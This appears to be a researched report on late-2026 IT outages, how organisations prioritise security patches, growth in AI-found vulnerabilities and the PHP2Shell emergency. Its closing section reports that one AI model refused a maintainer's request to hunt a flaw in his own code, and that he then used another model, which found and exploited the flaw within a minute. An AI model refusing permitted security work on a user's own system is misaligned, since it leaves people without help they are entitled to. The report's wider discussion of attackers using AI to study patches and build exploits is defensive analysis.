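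| Apple, 17 November | Faulty internal update | Possible; the update's purpose is not public |

The Microsoft 365 outage cut off email and other services for almost 24 hours, according to the times in 365Fanatic's *Microsoft 365 outage 12 November 2026* (2026). It stemmed from an update Microsoft made in July to the gateway servers that carry traffic to its email service. Constantin (2026) explains in *Microsoft blames its Microsoft 365 outage on a dormant July bug* that under heavy load, the update made processes inside a server compete for the same resource until the server ran out of processing power and memory. Microsoft missed this in testing because it mainly tested weaker machines, where the problem was milder.

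The update ran without trouble for more than three months. Then, on 12 November, traffic from Teams, Microsoft's chat and meeting program, moved onto the gateways at the busiest time of day in North America, while nearly 14% of their capacity was out of service, according to Microsoft's *Post Incident Report* (2026). As each server failed, its traffic moved to the next, which then failed too. Within two hours more than 80% of the servers had stopped responding. Microsoft's usual methods could not quickly undo a change made several months earlier, so engineers had to write a new update.

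*Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that Microsoft has called the July change a network fix but did not specify its goal. The change may or may not have been related to security. The October update was not the cause, because the defect was specific to a configuration used for the email service and did not exist in standard Windows.

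Flights across the United States stopped for more than four hours after a technical problem. *Nationwide Ground Stop*, from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), gives the time of the problem as about 3:30 p.m. Eastern. The agency blamed unstable old equipment. Its initial investigation pointed to two sites, including one in Arkansas where a contractor, L3Harris, had been installing a new network router. Unnamed sources in CBS News' *FAA lifts nationwide ground stop* (2026) blamed a network update that had caused a restart and a crash. Two days later, the agency and L3Harris were still testing routers from Texas and Arkansas, according to Kite's *FAA ground stop* (2026). A change to the network is therefore a likely cause, but nobody has shown that it was meant to fix a security flaw.

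JPMorgan Chase said a software bug had affected its internal hardware systems and delayed customers' payments. It did not say whether a recent patch had introduced the bug. Apple blamed an internal update for the failure of the App Store and other services, but an internal update can be anything from a security fix to a new feature.

An internal network that the NSA uses for classified communication went offline. The agency said only that some systems had suffered "temporary degradation during scheduled routine maintenance". Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, told Fox News that patching after October's warning about PHP flaws had caused some systems to "not come back up", and that this had happened at the NSA. The two statements are compatible, since installing patches is a normal part of maintenance. The patches were for PHP, so Microsoft's October update didn't cause this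 outage either.

*Classified communications network at the National Security Agency goes down* (Tucker and Toropin, 2026) also reports Clayton's broader explanation that many organisations were upgrading old systems at the same time, and that taking a system down and restarting it sometimes goes wrong. This fits the evidence better than a theory about security patches alone. Four of the five outages probably followed a change to a working system, whatever the reason for it.

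The timing may still be largely coincidence. Mark Giles, research director at Ookla, which owns the outage-tracking site Downdetector, found nothing linking the failures. Downdetector normally records slightly more than one large outage a week in the United States, and it recorded four that week. But the total for the past 30 days was typical because October had been quiet, and large outages have become less common since about 2022. Microsoft's outage alone accounted for about 3.9 million of the week's 6.4 million American reports.

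Giles's figures are good evidence that hurried patching was not yet causing many more large outages, though they can't show what caused any particular one. Downdetector relies on complaints from the public, so it misses failures on internal networks such as the NSA's. It would also be a poor way to detect small failures caused by patching, such as a botched update that a company's staff spent a weekend repairing.

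### Weighing a faulty patch against a late one

The harm from a faulty patch is usually obvious and often short-lived. The harm from delaying a patch is harder to judge, because a company may not notice an intruder for months. Google said in a report described by Grantham-Philips and colleagues that attackers were already using language models to study released patches. The October update gave them more than a thousand fixes to study. Around the end of August, more than 100 companies and organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, had warned in an open letter that the time available for patching was shrinking.

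However, CyberScoop quotes Dustin Childs of the security company Trend Micro as saying in September that exploitation had not risen in proportion to the number of flaws "yet", and attackers were known to be using only one of October's flaws when Microsoft released the update. Microsoft also tells security companies about some flaws in advance so that their products can detect attacks while customers are still testing the update. A short delay in installing it is therefore less dangerous than its size suggests.

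A short delay to test an update can be worthwhile when a longer one is not. Suppose, using invented figures, that an update has a 2% chance of stopping a company's work for a day, at a cost of $1 million. The expected loss is $20,000. Each week without the update brings a 0.1% chance of a break-in costing $20 million, which is also an expected loss of $20,000. If a three-day trial on a few laptops catches nine faults in ten, it saves $18,000 and adds about $8,600 in risk from the delay, so it is worthwhile. Waiting another four days could save at most the remaining $2,000 and would add about $11,400 in risk, so the company should install the update after the trial.

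The answer changes if attackers are already using a flaw that the company is exposed to. If this raises the weekly chance of a break-in to 1%, even the three-day trial adds about $86,000 in expected losses to save $18,000. In that case, the company should install the update at once, or apply a temporary workaround if there is one.

Waiting longer would not have prevented every outage in November. Microsoft's defect stayed hidden for more than three months, so a customer testing a similar update would probably have finished its trial without finding anything wrong. Load tests on the more powerful machines would have been more likely to catch the defect, and a faster way to reverse old changes would have shortened the outage. Such measures let an organisation install updates quickly with less risk, but they take money and time to set up, and a team that spends the whole month on the current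 update has little money or time to spare.

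## Choosing what to patch first: exploited-flaw lists and risk scores

A company that can't install every patch promptly has to decide which ones can wait. It can postpone most of them fairly safely if it chooses well, because attackers use only a small share of known flaws. *100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that VulnCheck had counted 100,222 CVEs for the year by the afternoon of 13 November and that, according to VulnCheck, attackers consistently exploit about 1.4% of CVEs. Nobody can identify that 1.4% in advance, so security teams combine public scores and lists with what they know about their own systems.

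### Severity scores and predictions

The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) rates the severity of a flaw from 0 to 10. Scores from 7.0 to 8.9 are high, and scores of 9.0 or above are critical. The published number is usually the base score, which combines how easily an attacker can reach and use the flaw with how much damage it allows. In version 3.1, a flaw that gives full control to anyone who can reach the program over a network typically scores 9.8. If the attacker needs an ordinary user account first, the score drops to 8.8.

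The CVSS base score doesn't depend on whether anyone is attacking the flaw or on what the affected computer is used for. CVSS has optional adjustments for both, but many teams sort by the base score alone. Sorting this way also produces many ties, such as the 32 PostgreSQL flaws in November that all scored 8.8.

Low scores can mislead too. *This week's exploited flaws scored low on CVSS* (Alum, 2026) lists flaws that attackers were using around the start of November. One in VMware's ESXi software for running virtual computers scored 2.7, one in a product from the software company Ivanti scored 4.3, and one in the website software Drupal had no score. A rule like "patch everything above 7" will therefore miss some attacks. Alum writes for a security vendor and picked these cases to make a point, so they don't show how often attackers use low-rated flaws.

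The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) estimates the probability that attackers will exploit a given CVE in the next 30 days. It uses a statistical model, trained on past attacks, to identify features that tend to precede exploitation, such as published attack code or a widely used product, and it updates its estimates every day. EPSS doesn't measure the damage an attack would do. Its scores cover exploitation anywhere in the world, so a score of 40% doesn't mean that a particular company has a 40% chance of being attacked.

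The US agency CISA has kept the Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalog since 2021. It adds a flaw when the flaw has a CVE number, there is reliable evidence that attackers have already used it, and there is a clear remedy, such as a patch. An entry is therefore a good reason to act quickly. A flaw's absence from the catalog is weaker evidence of safety, because someone has to detect an attack and report it before CISA can list the flaw.

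EPSS and the KEV catalog don't help much with the reports waiting in maintainers' private queues, because both need a published CVE. Most of Anthropic's unpatched reports were still secret in November. A maintainer deciding which of them to fix first has to rely on severity and a judgment about how people use the software.

### Decision trees and CISA's new deadlines

Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC), developed at Carnegie Mellon University, replaces the score with a decision tree. An analyst answers a few questions about a flaw, including whether attackers are using it, whether they can automate the attack and how exposed the system is. Each combination of answers leads to an action, such as deferring the patch or installing it immediately or at the next scheduled time. People can see why a flaw received its priority, which is harder with a single number. But the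 tree has only a few outcomes, so a team with 200 flaws marked "immediate" still has to rank them.

CISA adopted a similar approach for US civilian agencies on 10 June 2026. CISA's *BOD 26-04* (2026), a binding order, sets deadlines according to four questions:

- Can the public reach the vulnerable system?
- Is the flaw in the KEV catalog?
- Can an attacker automate every step needed to exploit it?
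- Would the attacker gain partial or total control?

CISA publishes answers to the last three questions for every CVE through its Vulnrichment programme and other services, but each agency has to answer the question about exposure itself.

CISA gives agencies three days, 14 days, 60 days or until the next system upgrade to patch a flaw, according to 陳 (2026) in *美國CISA改漏洞管理規則，最高風險漏洞3天內須修補*. The three-day limit includes weekends. It applies, for example, to a known exploited flaw on a publicly reachable system if attackers can automate the attack or gain total control. An agency that can't patch in time has to switch the system off or take it off the internet.

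In some cases, CISA (2026) also requires agencies to check whether an intruder got in before they patched, since patching doesn't remove someone who is already inside. A new column in the KEV catalog marks the flaws that require this check.

ExecutiveGov reports that the order replaces two earlier directives, one of which set deadlines by CVSS score. The new order explicitly allows agencies to leave lower-risk flaws for later, which matters as much to an overloaded team as the shorter deadlines do. Private companies don't have to comply, though Inside Privacy quotes CISA's acting director, Nick Anderson, as strongly encouraging others to adopt similar rules.

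A team has to know what it owns before it can judge its exposure. In *There's only so much code*, a blog post from Cisco's security research group Talos, Dontje (2026) recalls the 2021 flaw in log4j, a component that records what a program does. Almost every organisation had log4j somewhere, usually inside another product, and many had to find out whether they used it before they could plan a response. The new directive therefore tells agencies to identify and label every system that the public can reach.

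### Five flaws in three orders

Suppose a retailer has found five flaws and has time to fix two of them this week. All the figures are invented.

| Flaw | CVSS | In KEV | EPSS | Internet-facing | Loss if attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test server: a stranger can take full control | 9.8 | No | 30% | No | $20,000 |
| Design program: a booby-trapped file runs the attacker's code | 8.8 | No | 2% | No | $200,000 |
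| Payroll database: full control, but the attack is difficult | 8.1 | No | 5% | No | $3 million |
| Remote-access gateway: a stranger can read staff passwords | 7.5 | Yes | 95% | Yes | $2 million |
| Web shop: a stranger can alter some pages | 5.3 | No | 40% | Yes | $500,000 |

Sorting by severity puts the test server and the design program at the top, but sorting by likely exploitation puts the gateway and the web shop there.

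To include exposure and importance, the team needs a rough estimate of its own risk. It might assume that if attackers exploit a flaw anywhere this month, they have a 10% chance of reaching an internet-facing system at this company and a 1% chance of reaching an internal one. The expected loss over the month is then:

**expected loss = chance of exploitation × chance of reaching this system × loss if attacked**

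The web shop's expected loss is 40% × 10% × $500,000, or $20,000. Attackers are already using the gateway flaw, so the team counts its chance of exploitation as 100%, which gives an expected loss of $200,000. The payroll database comes to $1,500, the test server to $60 and the design program to $40.

| Order | By severity | By exploitation | By expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Test server | Gateway | Gateway |
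| 2 | Design program | Web shop | Web shop |
| 3 | Payroll database | Test server | Payroll database |
| 4 | Gateway | Payroll database | Test server |
| 5 | Web shop | Design program | Design program |

If the team fixes the two most severe flaws, its expected loss from the other three is $221,500, compared with $1,600 if it fixes the flaws in the gateway and the web shop instead.

Even rough estimates can be useful. The gateway's figure would have to be more than ten times too high before it lost first place. The web shop's rank is less certain, because with an EPSS score of 2% its expected loss would be $1,000, less than the payroll database's. The formula also treats the flaws as separate, although an intruder might use a password stolen from the gateway to attack the payroll database. That possibility makes patching the gateway even more urgent, and it is also a reason not to forget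 the internal flaws.

This kind of ranking works best when each flaw has its own patch. Microsoft bundles its Windows fixes into a package, so a company can only choose which computers get it first.

### How many flaws attackers use

The case for selective patching depends on attackers exploiting only a small share of flaws, and estimates of that share depend on what people count. The exploitation-tracking website Zero Day Clock counted 57,883 CVEs published in the first eight months of 2026. Over the same months, 674 flaws first appeared in one or more catalogues of exploited flaws, including CISA's and VulnCheck's. Google's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) counted only 141 exploited flaws in that period, according to Greig (2026). The catalogues presumably draw on more sources or accept weaker evidence.

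Dividing 674 by 57,883 gives 1.2%, close to VulnCheck's share, but Zero Day Clock advises against the calculation. More organisations may now issue CVE numbers, so the number of CVEs can rise without any change in the software or the attacks. The two numbers also cover partly different flaws, because a catalogue can list a flaw years after the flaw was published. Attackers have had little time to use the newest flaws, so a rapid rise in CVEs temporarily lowers the share even if attackers eventually use the same proportion of them.

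Growth rates avoid some of these problems, since each source compares its own counts over time.

| Source | Comparison | Exploited flaws | All CVEs |
|---|---|---|---|
| VulnCheck | First half of 2026 with the previous six months | +10% | +45% |
| Talos, using the KEV catalog | January–September 2026 with a year earlier | +37% | +105% |
| Google | Monthly average, January–August 2026 with 2025 | +67% | about +80% |

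The first row comes from VulnCheck's half-year report, as The Next Web describes it, and the second from Rosendahl (2026), in *The Q3 Vulnerability Pulse*. The 80% in the last row is approximate because it combines Zero Day Clock's total with Cornelißen's total for 2025.

Exploitation grew more slowly than the number of CVEs in all three comparisons, though the gap is wide in the VulnCheck and Talos figures and small in Google's. This supports the view that attackers have little interest in most of the additional flaws, at least so far. But the number of exploited flaws matters more to a security team than their share of the total. If attackers use a third more flaws than they did last year, the team has more urgent work, even if those flaws are a smaller share of all CVEs.

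Rosendahl also found that 33% of the KEV entries concerned CVEs from 2025 or earlier. Attackers clearly still find computers without the older patches, so a team that postpones a patch has to keep checking whether the flaw has become more dangerous. CISA listed 29% of the catalog's 2026 CVEs on the day they were published. That was only two percentage points more than in 2025, which Rosendahl takes as a sign that there was no "zero-day apocalypse".

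Krebs on Security cites Tyler Reguly of the security company Fortra, who counted 26 Microsoft flaws in the KEV catalog for 2026 by 13 October and advised security teams to patch those first. That is about 0.6% of the more than 4,000 flaws Microsoft had fixed that year, though it may not be the share that attackers had used.

The two numbers may not cover the same flaws. Reguly's count may include flaws that Microsoft patched in earlier years and CISA listed in 2026, and the article doesn't give patch dates. If Microsoft's entries resemble the rest of the catalog, about 17 of the 26 are from 2026, which would lower the share to about 0.4%.

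Talos counted 975 flaws in Microsoft's September update, and Dontje reports that attackers had exploited three of them, or 0.3%. That was only six weeks after the update, so the number could still rise.

This evidence shows that attackers ignore most flaws, but it does not directly show that companies which patch selectively suffer fewer break-ins. Testing that would require comparing companies with similar systems and different patching rules, and counting the outages that patches cause as well as the attacks they prevent.

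### Whether past attacks are still a good guide

Attackers may have ignored most flaws because writing a working exploit took skill and time. If AI models can now do that work easily, attackers could start using flaws that weren't worth the effort before. EPSS would adjust only after it had data on the new attacks, and the KEV catalog would list each flaw only after someone had exploited it. A company that postponed 98% of its patches based on old statistics would then have many unpatched flaws that attackers could use.

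Google's report contains some of the best evidence for this worry. It compares the flaws published and exploited from January to August 2026 with those of 2025, and includes risk ratings by Google's analysts. They call a flaw high-risk if an attacker can use it reliably, usually on a wide scale, to cause notable direct damage with no major obstacle. Monthly disclosures of such flaws rose from 131 in January to 350 in August, according to Woollacott (2026), in *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing, but AI is changing the types of flaw*. They made up only about 3% of all monthly disclosures, which rose from 5,045 to 10,740.

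The report also found that AI-discovered flaws are more likely than others to allow remote code execution (Mascellino, 2026, *AI-Found Vulnerabilities More Likely to Enable RCE, Google Says*). This lets an attacker run programs on someone else's computer from a distance, often as the first step in taking it over. According to Markovic (2026, *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want*), half of the AI-discovered flaws allowed it.

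This may reflect how researchers choose what to scan and report, rather than a special ability of AI models to find dangerous flaws. Many researchers will scan software where a serious flaw would matter. They may also report the worst findings first, or credit AI more readily when the result is impressive. A fair test would have people and models search the same code and report everything they found. For a team setting priorities, the cause matters less than the possibility that the flaws it receives from AI searches are more dangerous than the average CVE.

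Attackers also appear to be exploiting more flaws that are already public. In Google's figures, the average number of exploited flaws rose from 10.5 a month in 2025 to 18 in the first eight months of 2026, while zero-days rose from eight to 11. If the larger figures include the zero-days, other exploited flaws rose from 2.5 a month to seven. Google's analysts suggest that attackers may find it easier to have AI compare a patched program with the old version, or study published attack code, than to discover new flaws.

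An AI research agent from the company Hacktron AI found CVE-2026-1731, a flaw in BeyondTrust's remote-access software, without human direction. According to Greig, Google saw one group of attackers exploiting the flaw within four days of its publication and five more groups within seven. The attackers stole data and installed malicious software. Google's account doesn't establish that any of these groups used AI.

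In May, Google also reported the first zero-day exploit that it believed an attacker had developed with AI. The attacker planned to use it widely, but Google may have prevented this by finding the exploit first. By November, Google's *The era of autonomous attacks has arrived* (2026) described attackers as moving towards attacks that AI carries out by itself. The article promotes Google's AI defence product, so the company has an interest in the warning, but it also has a better view of attacks than most.

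VulnCheck, however, concluded that attackers were no more or less likely to target AI-found flaws than others, according to CyberScoop. Garrity identified 1,061 flaws attributed to AI-assisted discovery in the first half of 2026 and found that attackers had exploited 14, or 1.3%, about the same rate as for all flaws. He called AI-assisted discovery "overhyped relative to the evidence available today".

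The sample is too small to rule out a moderate difference. With 14 cases in 1,061, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.8% to 2.2%. Many of the flaws were probably also very new, since Anthropic introduced Mythos Preview only in April. Infosecurity Magazine's *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild, Research Shows* reports that only 126 of Anthropic's more than 23,000 findings had led to published CVEs.

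The 1,061 flaws are also unlikely to be all of those found with AI. In November, Josh Bressers of VulnCheck said that AI searches were driving "a majority of what we're seeing". If he is right, finders often don't mention using AI, and the flaws they do credit to it may not be typical. The comparison also doesn't test the central worry, because an attacker with a good model could exploit flaws that people found without AI.

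Estimates of attack speed differ even more:

| Source | Finding |
|---|---|
| VulnCheck, first half of 2026 | Half of exploited flaws had a confirmed attack within 80 days of disclosure, compared with 120 days a year earlier |
| VulnCheck, first half of 2026 | About 23% had one on or before the day of disclosure |
| Rapid7, third quarter of 2026 | 71% of exploitation began within a week of disclosure |
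| Rapid7, third quarter of 2026 | Attackers exploited high-severity flaws within three days on average |

The VulnCheck figures come from The Decoder, and those from the security company Rapid7 come from *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure* (Pogorelec, 2026) and *High-Severity Flaws Exploited in Three Days as Ransomware Dominates Q3* (Townsend, 2026). A three-month difference can't plausibly explain the gap between the two companies' figures. VulnCheck logged 495 exploited flaws, many of them probably old ones that attackers had only recently begun to exploit, while Rapid7 may track a smaller set of prominent new flaws. Both companies' figures cover only exploited flaws, so they can't show how likely attackers are to exploit a new one.

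Townsend also reports that AI appeared in only 8% of the incidents Rapid7 tracked, which weighs against claims that AI already drives most attacks. The figure is probably an underestimate, because investigators who find a working exploit often can't tell whether a model helped to write it.

The evidence so far supports postponing most patches, but it gives less support to choosing which to apply first by past exploitation alone. Faster attacks make it risky to wait for a KEV entry before patching an exposed system. Exposure and the value of the system are safer guides because they don't depend on past attacks. In *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000*, Abdullahi (2026) also recommends combining exploitation data with exposure and business impact. The retailer would therefore patch its web shop this week, even though nobody has exploited the flaw yet, and patch the test server later.

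### The records behind the rankings

All these methods rely on a few public records, and the organisations that keep them face the same shortage of capacity as the people who fix software. The CVE Program issues and publishes identification numbers for flaws. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology then adds information to the records in its National Vulnerability Database (NVD), including severity scores and lists of affected products. Many scanners use those lists to work out which of a company's computers have a given flaw, so if a list is missing, the people who need to patch the flaw may not find it.

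Greig reports, citing CISA, that the number of CVEs submitted to the NVD rose by 263% between 2020 and 2025, and was a third higher in the first three months of 2026 than a year earlier. These figures cover only the period before Mythos Preview. According to Rosendahl, the total for 2026 had just passed 70,000 at the end of September. The tracking site CVE.ICU listed 97,664 by the morning of 14 November. If the counts are comparable, about 600 CVEs a day appeared between those dates, up from about 350 a day in August.

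In September, CISA cited experts who expected 96,000 CVEs by the end of the year, but the total passed that number almost seven weeks before then. CVE numbers assigned in the normal sequence also reached six digits after the year, and Rosendahl advised readers to check that their software could handle them.

AI-generated text also makes it harder to tell whether attack code exists, one of the signs teams use to predict exploitation. VulnCheck's researchers had reviewed more than 17,800 public exploits and write-ups by mid-August, compared with just over 20,000 in all of 2025. Peterson (2026) reports in *Death By 20,000 PoCs* that fake AI-written exploits have become common for prominent flaws. However, the most common reason for rejecting a project on GitHub was that it contained no exploit code. An automated system that treats every such project as a working exploit will give some flaws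 too high a priority.

CISA maintains the KEV catalog, publishes the Vulnrichment data and funds the CVE Program. In June, PYMNTS's *CISA Shifts Focus to Risk Management Amid AI Surge and Hiring Push* (2026) described an agency with a depleted workforce and many new AI duties, which was trying to hire and had adopted a strategy of "ruthless" prioritisation. CISA's new directive gave other agencies 60 days to revise their procedures and 180 days to apply the system fully. The final deadline is 7 December, so it is too early to say whether they can meet the three-day limit.

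Some people responsible for these records dislike the dramatic names for the problem. Hendrix and Faler found at least 25, including "Vulnpocalypse" and "Patchmageddon". At the Black Hat security conference in August, Lindsey Cerkovnik, then a branch chief for vulnerability response at CISA, recalled a presenter at a CVE Program meeting who wanted to "kill the word 'vulnpocalypse'" because it was inaccurate. Cerkovnik agreed that language matters, and argued that people find it harder to act on a serious threat when it has a silly name and sounds unsolvable.

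The exploitation figures largely support Cerkovnik. No organisation can study 100,000 flaws, but a company can check a few hundred exploited ones against a list of its own software, and most won't affect it. But organisations fully fixed only 26% of KEV flaws in 2025, according to the telecoms company Verizon's 2026 report on data breaches, cited in *Patching by severity is over. Here's what replaces it* (Heaton, 2026). The share was 38% the year before, according to Tenable. Over the same period, the median time to patch rose from 32 days to 43.

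## The PHP emergency of 21 October: fixing under a leaked warning

A median of 43 days to patch is far too slow when everyone learns of a critical flaw at once. On 21 October 2026, PHP's maintainers released emergency fixes for two such flaws. News of them had leaked the afternoon before, so for almost a day website owners knew they were at risk but had no patch to install.

PHP runs on web servers, where it builds pages and handles the data that visitors send. WordPress, Drupal and Joomla depend on it, as do more than 70% of websites by some estimates. The two flaws, CVE-2026-109618 and CVE-2026-109619, soon became known together as "PHP2Shell". Either could let an attacker run code on a server without logging in, and Redmond (2026), in *Critical PHP Security Release Coming Tomorrow (October 21)*, gives both a severity of 9.2 out of 10. Both flaws were in the parts of PHP that manage memory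 and handle errors, which nearly every request uses.

### An old weakness without an agreed fix

In 2024, a developer noticed the first signs of the problem behind CVE-2026-109618 while fixing an issue found in PHP's first outside security audit in years, according to The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026). The foundation, a nonprofit that pays developers to work on PHP, had arranged the audit. The security team suspected that an attacker could exploit the problem but found no way to do so, and other flaws looked more urgent.

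The team drafted several fixes. Depending on the design, a fix could break existing programs, create a new way to crash a server, or force changes in many third-party extensions. The team made decisions by consensus, but its members couldn't agree and feared choosing wrongly, so work stopped and restarted for months. The foundation calls the delay "a structural failure" and blames both how the team made decisions and its lack of resources. A small group knew of the bug in 2024, as Ferreira (2026) reports in *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago*, but they knew of it as a possible weakness, without a working attack.

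The working attack came from an audit under Patch the Planet, an OpenAI programme that PHP had joined. The security firm Calif began the audit on 30 July 2026 and on 11 August reported a way to take over a server. OpenAI independently reported the same fault that day, and the security company Wiz reported another way to exploit it on 24 August. The audits showed that an old flaw was far more dangerous than its position in the queue suggested, whereas in the other open-source cases AI mostly added newly found flaws to the queue.

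The foundation made the fix its top priority from 11 August. Several people worked on it full time, and eventually through weekends, but the release still took 71 days, compared with Anthropic's May average of two weeks for serious flaws. More programmers might have shortened the work, though they would still have had to choose which drawback to accept. The security team has since begun to change its rules so that it can decide by majority. Between 1 July and mid-October, the team also published 15 CVEs and worked through more than 100 reports that were invalid, duplicates or impossible to reproduce.

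### The embargo breaks

PHP had planned to release the fixes on 22 October. Tom's Hardware's *Devastated forum user who accidentally broke the PHP news embargo comes clean* traces the leak to someone who had not known of any restrictions. Calif made matters worse by mistakenly publishing a video of its working attack, and copies kept circulating after Calif deleted it, according to Greig's *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August* (2026). PHP brought the release forward by a day but could not publish at once because developers were still packaging the fix. PHP Architect's *The PHP Podcast 2026.10.22* (2026) reports that Daniel Scherzer, who had joined the foundation in September, sent out the final changes at 6:30 in the morning after four hours' sleep.

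Some people had apparently tried to use the flaws before the fix came out. Two records come from honeypots, decoy servers that log what attackers try. *PHP2Shell* (Tsai, 2026) quotes Amazon as tracing one attempt to 17 October, three days before the leak. The sender could have found the flaw independently or known of it under the embargo. OffSeq, a security company that runs a smaller set of decoys, published the second record in *PHP2Shell in the wild* (2026).

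| Date (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 11 August | Calif and OpenAI report the fault to PHP |
| 17 October | Amazon's decoys record an attempt to exploit it |
| 20 October, about 15:00 | The two CVE numbers start circulating online |
| 20 October, 21:57 | The first suspicious request reaches OffSeq's decoys |
| 21 October, early | Chainguard publishes software containing the fix |
| 21 October, about 14:00 | PHP releases the fixed versions |
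| 19 November | PHP fixes seven more critical flaws |

Chainguard supplies ready-made software packages to companies. Like other distributors, it had received the patch in advance so that its customers could update at the agreed time. *PHP Foundation Says Chainguard Broke Security Embargo Ahead of Emergency Patches* (Gooding, 2026) reports the foundation's complaint that the company released the fix too soon. Attackers could then study the fix while everyone else was still waiting for it. Chainguard's chief executive, Dan Lorenc, replied that reports of exploitation justified releasing it early. *Chainguard Broke the php2shell Embargo* (Barnes, 2026) calls those reports unconvincing and the decision wrong.

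Barnes has the better case, given what people knew that morning. The foundation had examined several supposed exploits the previous evening and found none that worked, and Chainguard's release protected only Chainguard's own users. Amazon's finding gives Lorenc some support in hindsight, because it means somebody may have been trying to attack servers before the leak.

### Why some operators switched their sites off

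On the day of the emergency, *PHP Security Releases Fix Two Critical RCE Vulnerabilities* (Barnes, 2026) reported that PHP had no complete workaround to offer. People shared settings that might reduce the risk, but the PHP developer Gina Peter Banyard warned that "the only mitigation is patching / upgrading PHP". Companies and governments took hundreds of websites offline on 21 October. *PHP2Shell postmortem* (Irei, 2026) lists the BBC and the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, among the organisations that temporarily limited access to their sites.

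An owner can estimate the losses from going offline. PHP had announced when the fixes would arrive, so an outage that began that morning would probably be short. The damage from a break-in is much harder to limit, because an intruder can copy a database in minutes or leave a hidden way back in.

Suppose, with invented figures, that a day offline would cost a town council $5,000 and a break-in $2 million, because the server holds residents' records. Switching off is worthwhile if the chance of a break-in that day is above 0.25%. For an online shop that would lose $100,000 in sales from a day offline and $1 million from a break-in, the chance would have to be above 10%. Nobody could calculate the real chance on 21 October, but a video of a working attack was circulating, so a chance above 0.25% was easy to believe, though one above 10% for a particular shop was not.

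There were fewer attacks than many people had feared. In the first 48 hours OffSeq recorded attempts from only nine addresses, one of which sent 269 requests. Its decoys are too simple for anyone to take over, so they can't show whether the attempts would have worked on a real server. The internet company Cloudflare also saw attempts. According to SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive*, by 26 October attackers had broken into decoys a researcher had deliberately left vulnerable, but nobody had reported large-scale attacks. Nine days later Ferreira's headline described the exploit as "ravaging" servers, which is hard to reconcile with that report.

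Irei was still asking in December whether the episode had been a real emergency or an overreaction. The lack of mass attacks doesn't settle the question, since the response may have prevented them. *PHP2Shell explained* (Kerner, 2026) describes patching on a huge scale worldwide, which left attackers with fewer easy targets each day. Some intruders may also have got in unnoticed. But the rush to patch also did some damage, including the failure at the NSA in November.

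A short shutdown was a reasonable precaution for an organisation that held sensitive data and would lose little from a day offline. A quiet fortnight afterwards does not make that decision wrong, because it should be judged on what staff knew on 21 October. A shutdown is harder to defend for a site that held nothing private and that its owner could quickly rebuild from a backup.

### From PHP's release to a patched website

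For most websites, the release was only the first step. PHP's developers publish source code, Linux distributions package it for their own systems, and hosting companies install those packages on their servers. The owner of a small site may have no control over the last two steps. WordPress' *Critical PHP Security Release* (2026) urged site owners to act immediately, but WordPress can't install the fix for them because PHP is installed separately on the server. Many owners could only ask their hosting company whether it had updated PHP.

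Some hosting services had prepared before the release. The makers of Laravel, a popular toolkit for writing PHP sites, had worked with the foundation to get the fixed versions into the standard server images their customers use. This is efficient because one company's staff do the work for thousands of sites.

Old versions of PHP are much harder to deal with. The flaws go back to version 5.4, released in 2012, but the PHP project fixed only version 8.2 and later because it no longer supports the rest. OffSeq lists fixes for versions 7.4, 8.0 and 8.1 as source code, which someone still has to build and install. Upgrading to a supported version is safer in the long run, but a site written for PHP 7 may not work on PHP 8 without changes, and its original programmer may no longer be around to make them.

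It can be hard to tell whether a server has the patch. PHP fixed the 8.3 series in version 8.3.36, but a fully patched Ubuntu 24.04 server still reports 8.3.6, as sonic0002 (2026) explains in *PHP2Shell*. Canonical backports security fixes to the version it originally shipped without changing PHP's version number, so an owner who checks only that number may think a safe server is vulnerable. An owner may also think a vulnerable server is safe, because a server can have the new files on disk and keep running the old code until someone restarts the PHP process.

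The available adoption figures mostly describe the situation before the emergency. Greig cites an analysis by VirusTotal, a malware-scanning service, that found 5.1 million internet addresses running PHP:

| Version the address reported | Addresses | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Latest release before the emergency | 85,000 | 1.7% |
| Version that PHP no longer supports | at least 758,000 | at least 15% |

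The 1.7% figure understates how quickly owners patched, because distributions such as Ubuntu keep old version numbers on patched software. One address can also host thousands of sites. Still, if at least 15% of addresses run unsupported versions, hundreds of thousands of servers had no official fix to install.

Cisco's Talos group estimated that roughly half of vulnerable PHP systems might never be patched. This is much higher than VirusTotal's 15%, but the two figures are compatible because many servers hide their version and many supported servers have owners who no longer maintain them. The Talos figure is a forecast, and it will be hard to check later for the same reason that owners find it hard to check their own servers.

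Owners who patched in October soon had to patch again. On 23 October PHP warned of another flaw, CVE-2026-115560, which affected only sites with an unusual configuration. The Hacker News (2026) reports that PHP considered an attack unlikely, issued no emergency fix and recommended switching off one feature in the meantime. The fix was due in an update four weeks later (Arghire, 2026, *PHP Readies Critical Security Updates to Patch Another RCE Flaw*). On 19 November PHP fixed seven critical flaws, one of which existed because the October fix for PHP2Shell was incomplete (Arghire, 2026, *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities*). Any owner who had returned to a slow patching routine after October was exposed again.

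### Whether a rumour is enough

Two months before the PHP leak, Anil Madhavapeddy argued in *Just a rumour of a bug is enough* (2026) that such leaks were becoming much more dangerous. He is a professor of computer science at Cambridge and helps maintain the compiler for the programming language OCaml. In August he received a private report of a flaw in an OCaml library for web servers, which someone had found with an Anthropic model.

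Before looking closely at a fix, he told an AI agent roughly what kind of flaw to look for and pointed it at the affected code. Anthropic's model refused because of its security restrictions. DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model, found several related problems and attacked a test server on his own machine in under a minute. Later he posted the proposed fix publicly for other developers to review. Within about ten minutes, his website was receiving requests that matched the flaw. He concluded that an embargo no longer protects users if a vague hint is enough for someone else's agent to find the flaw.

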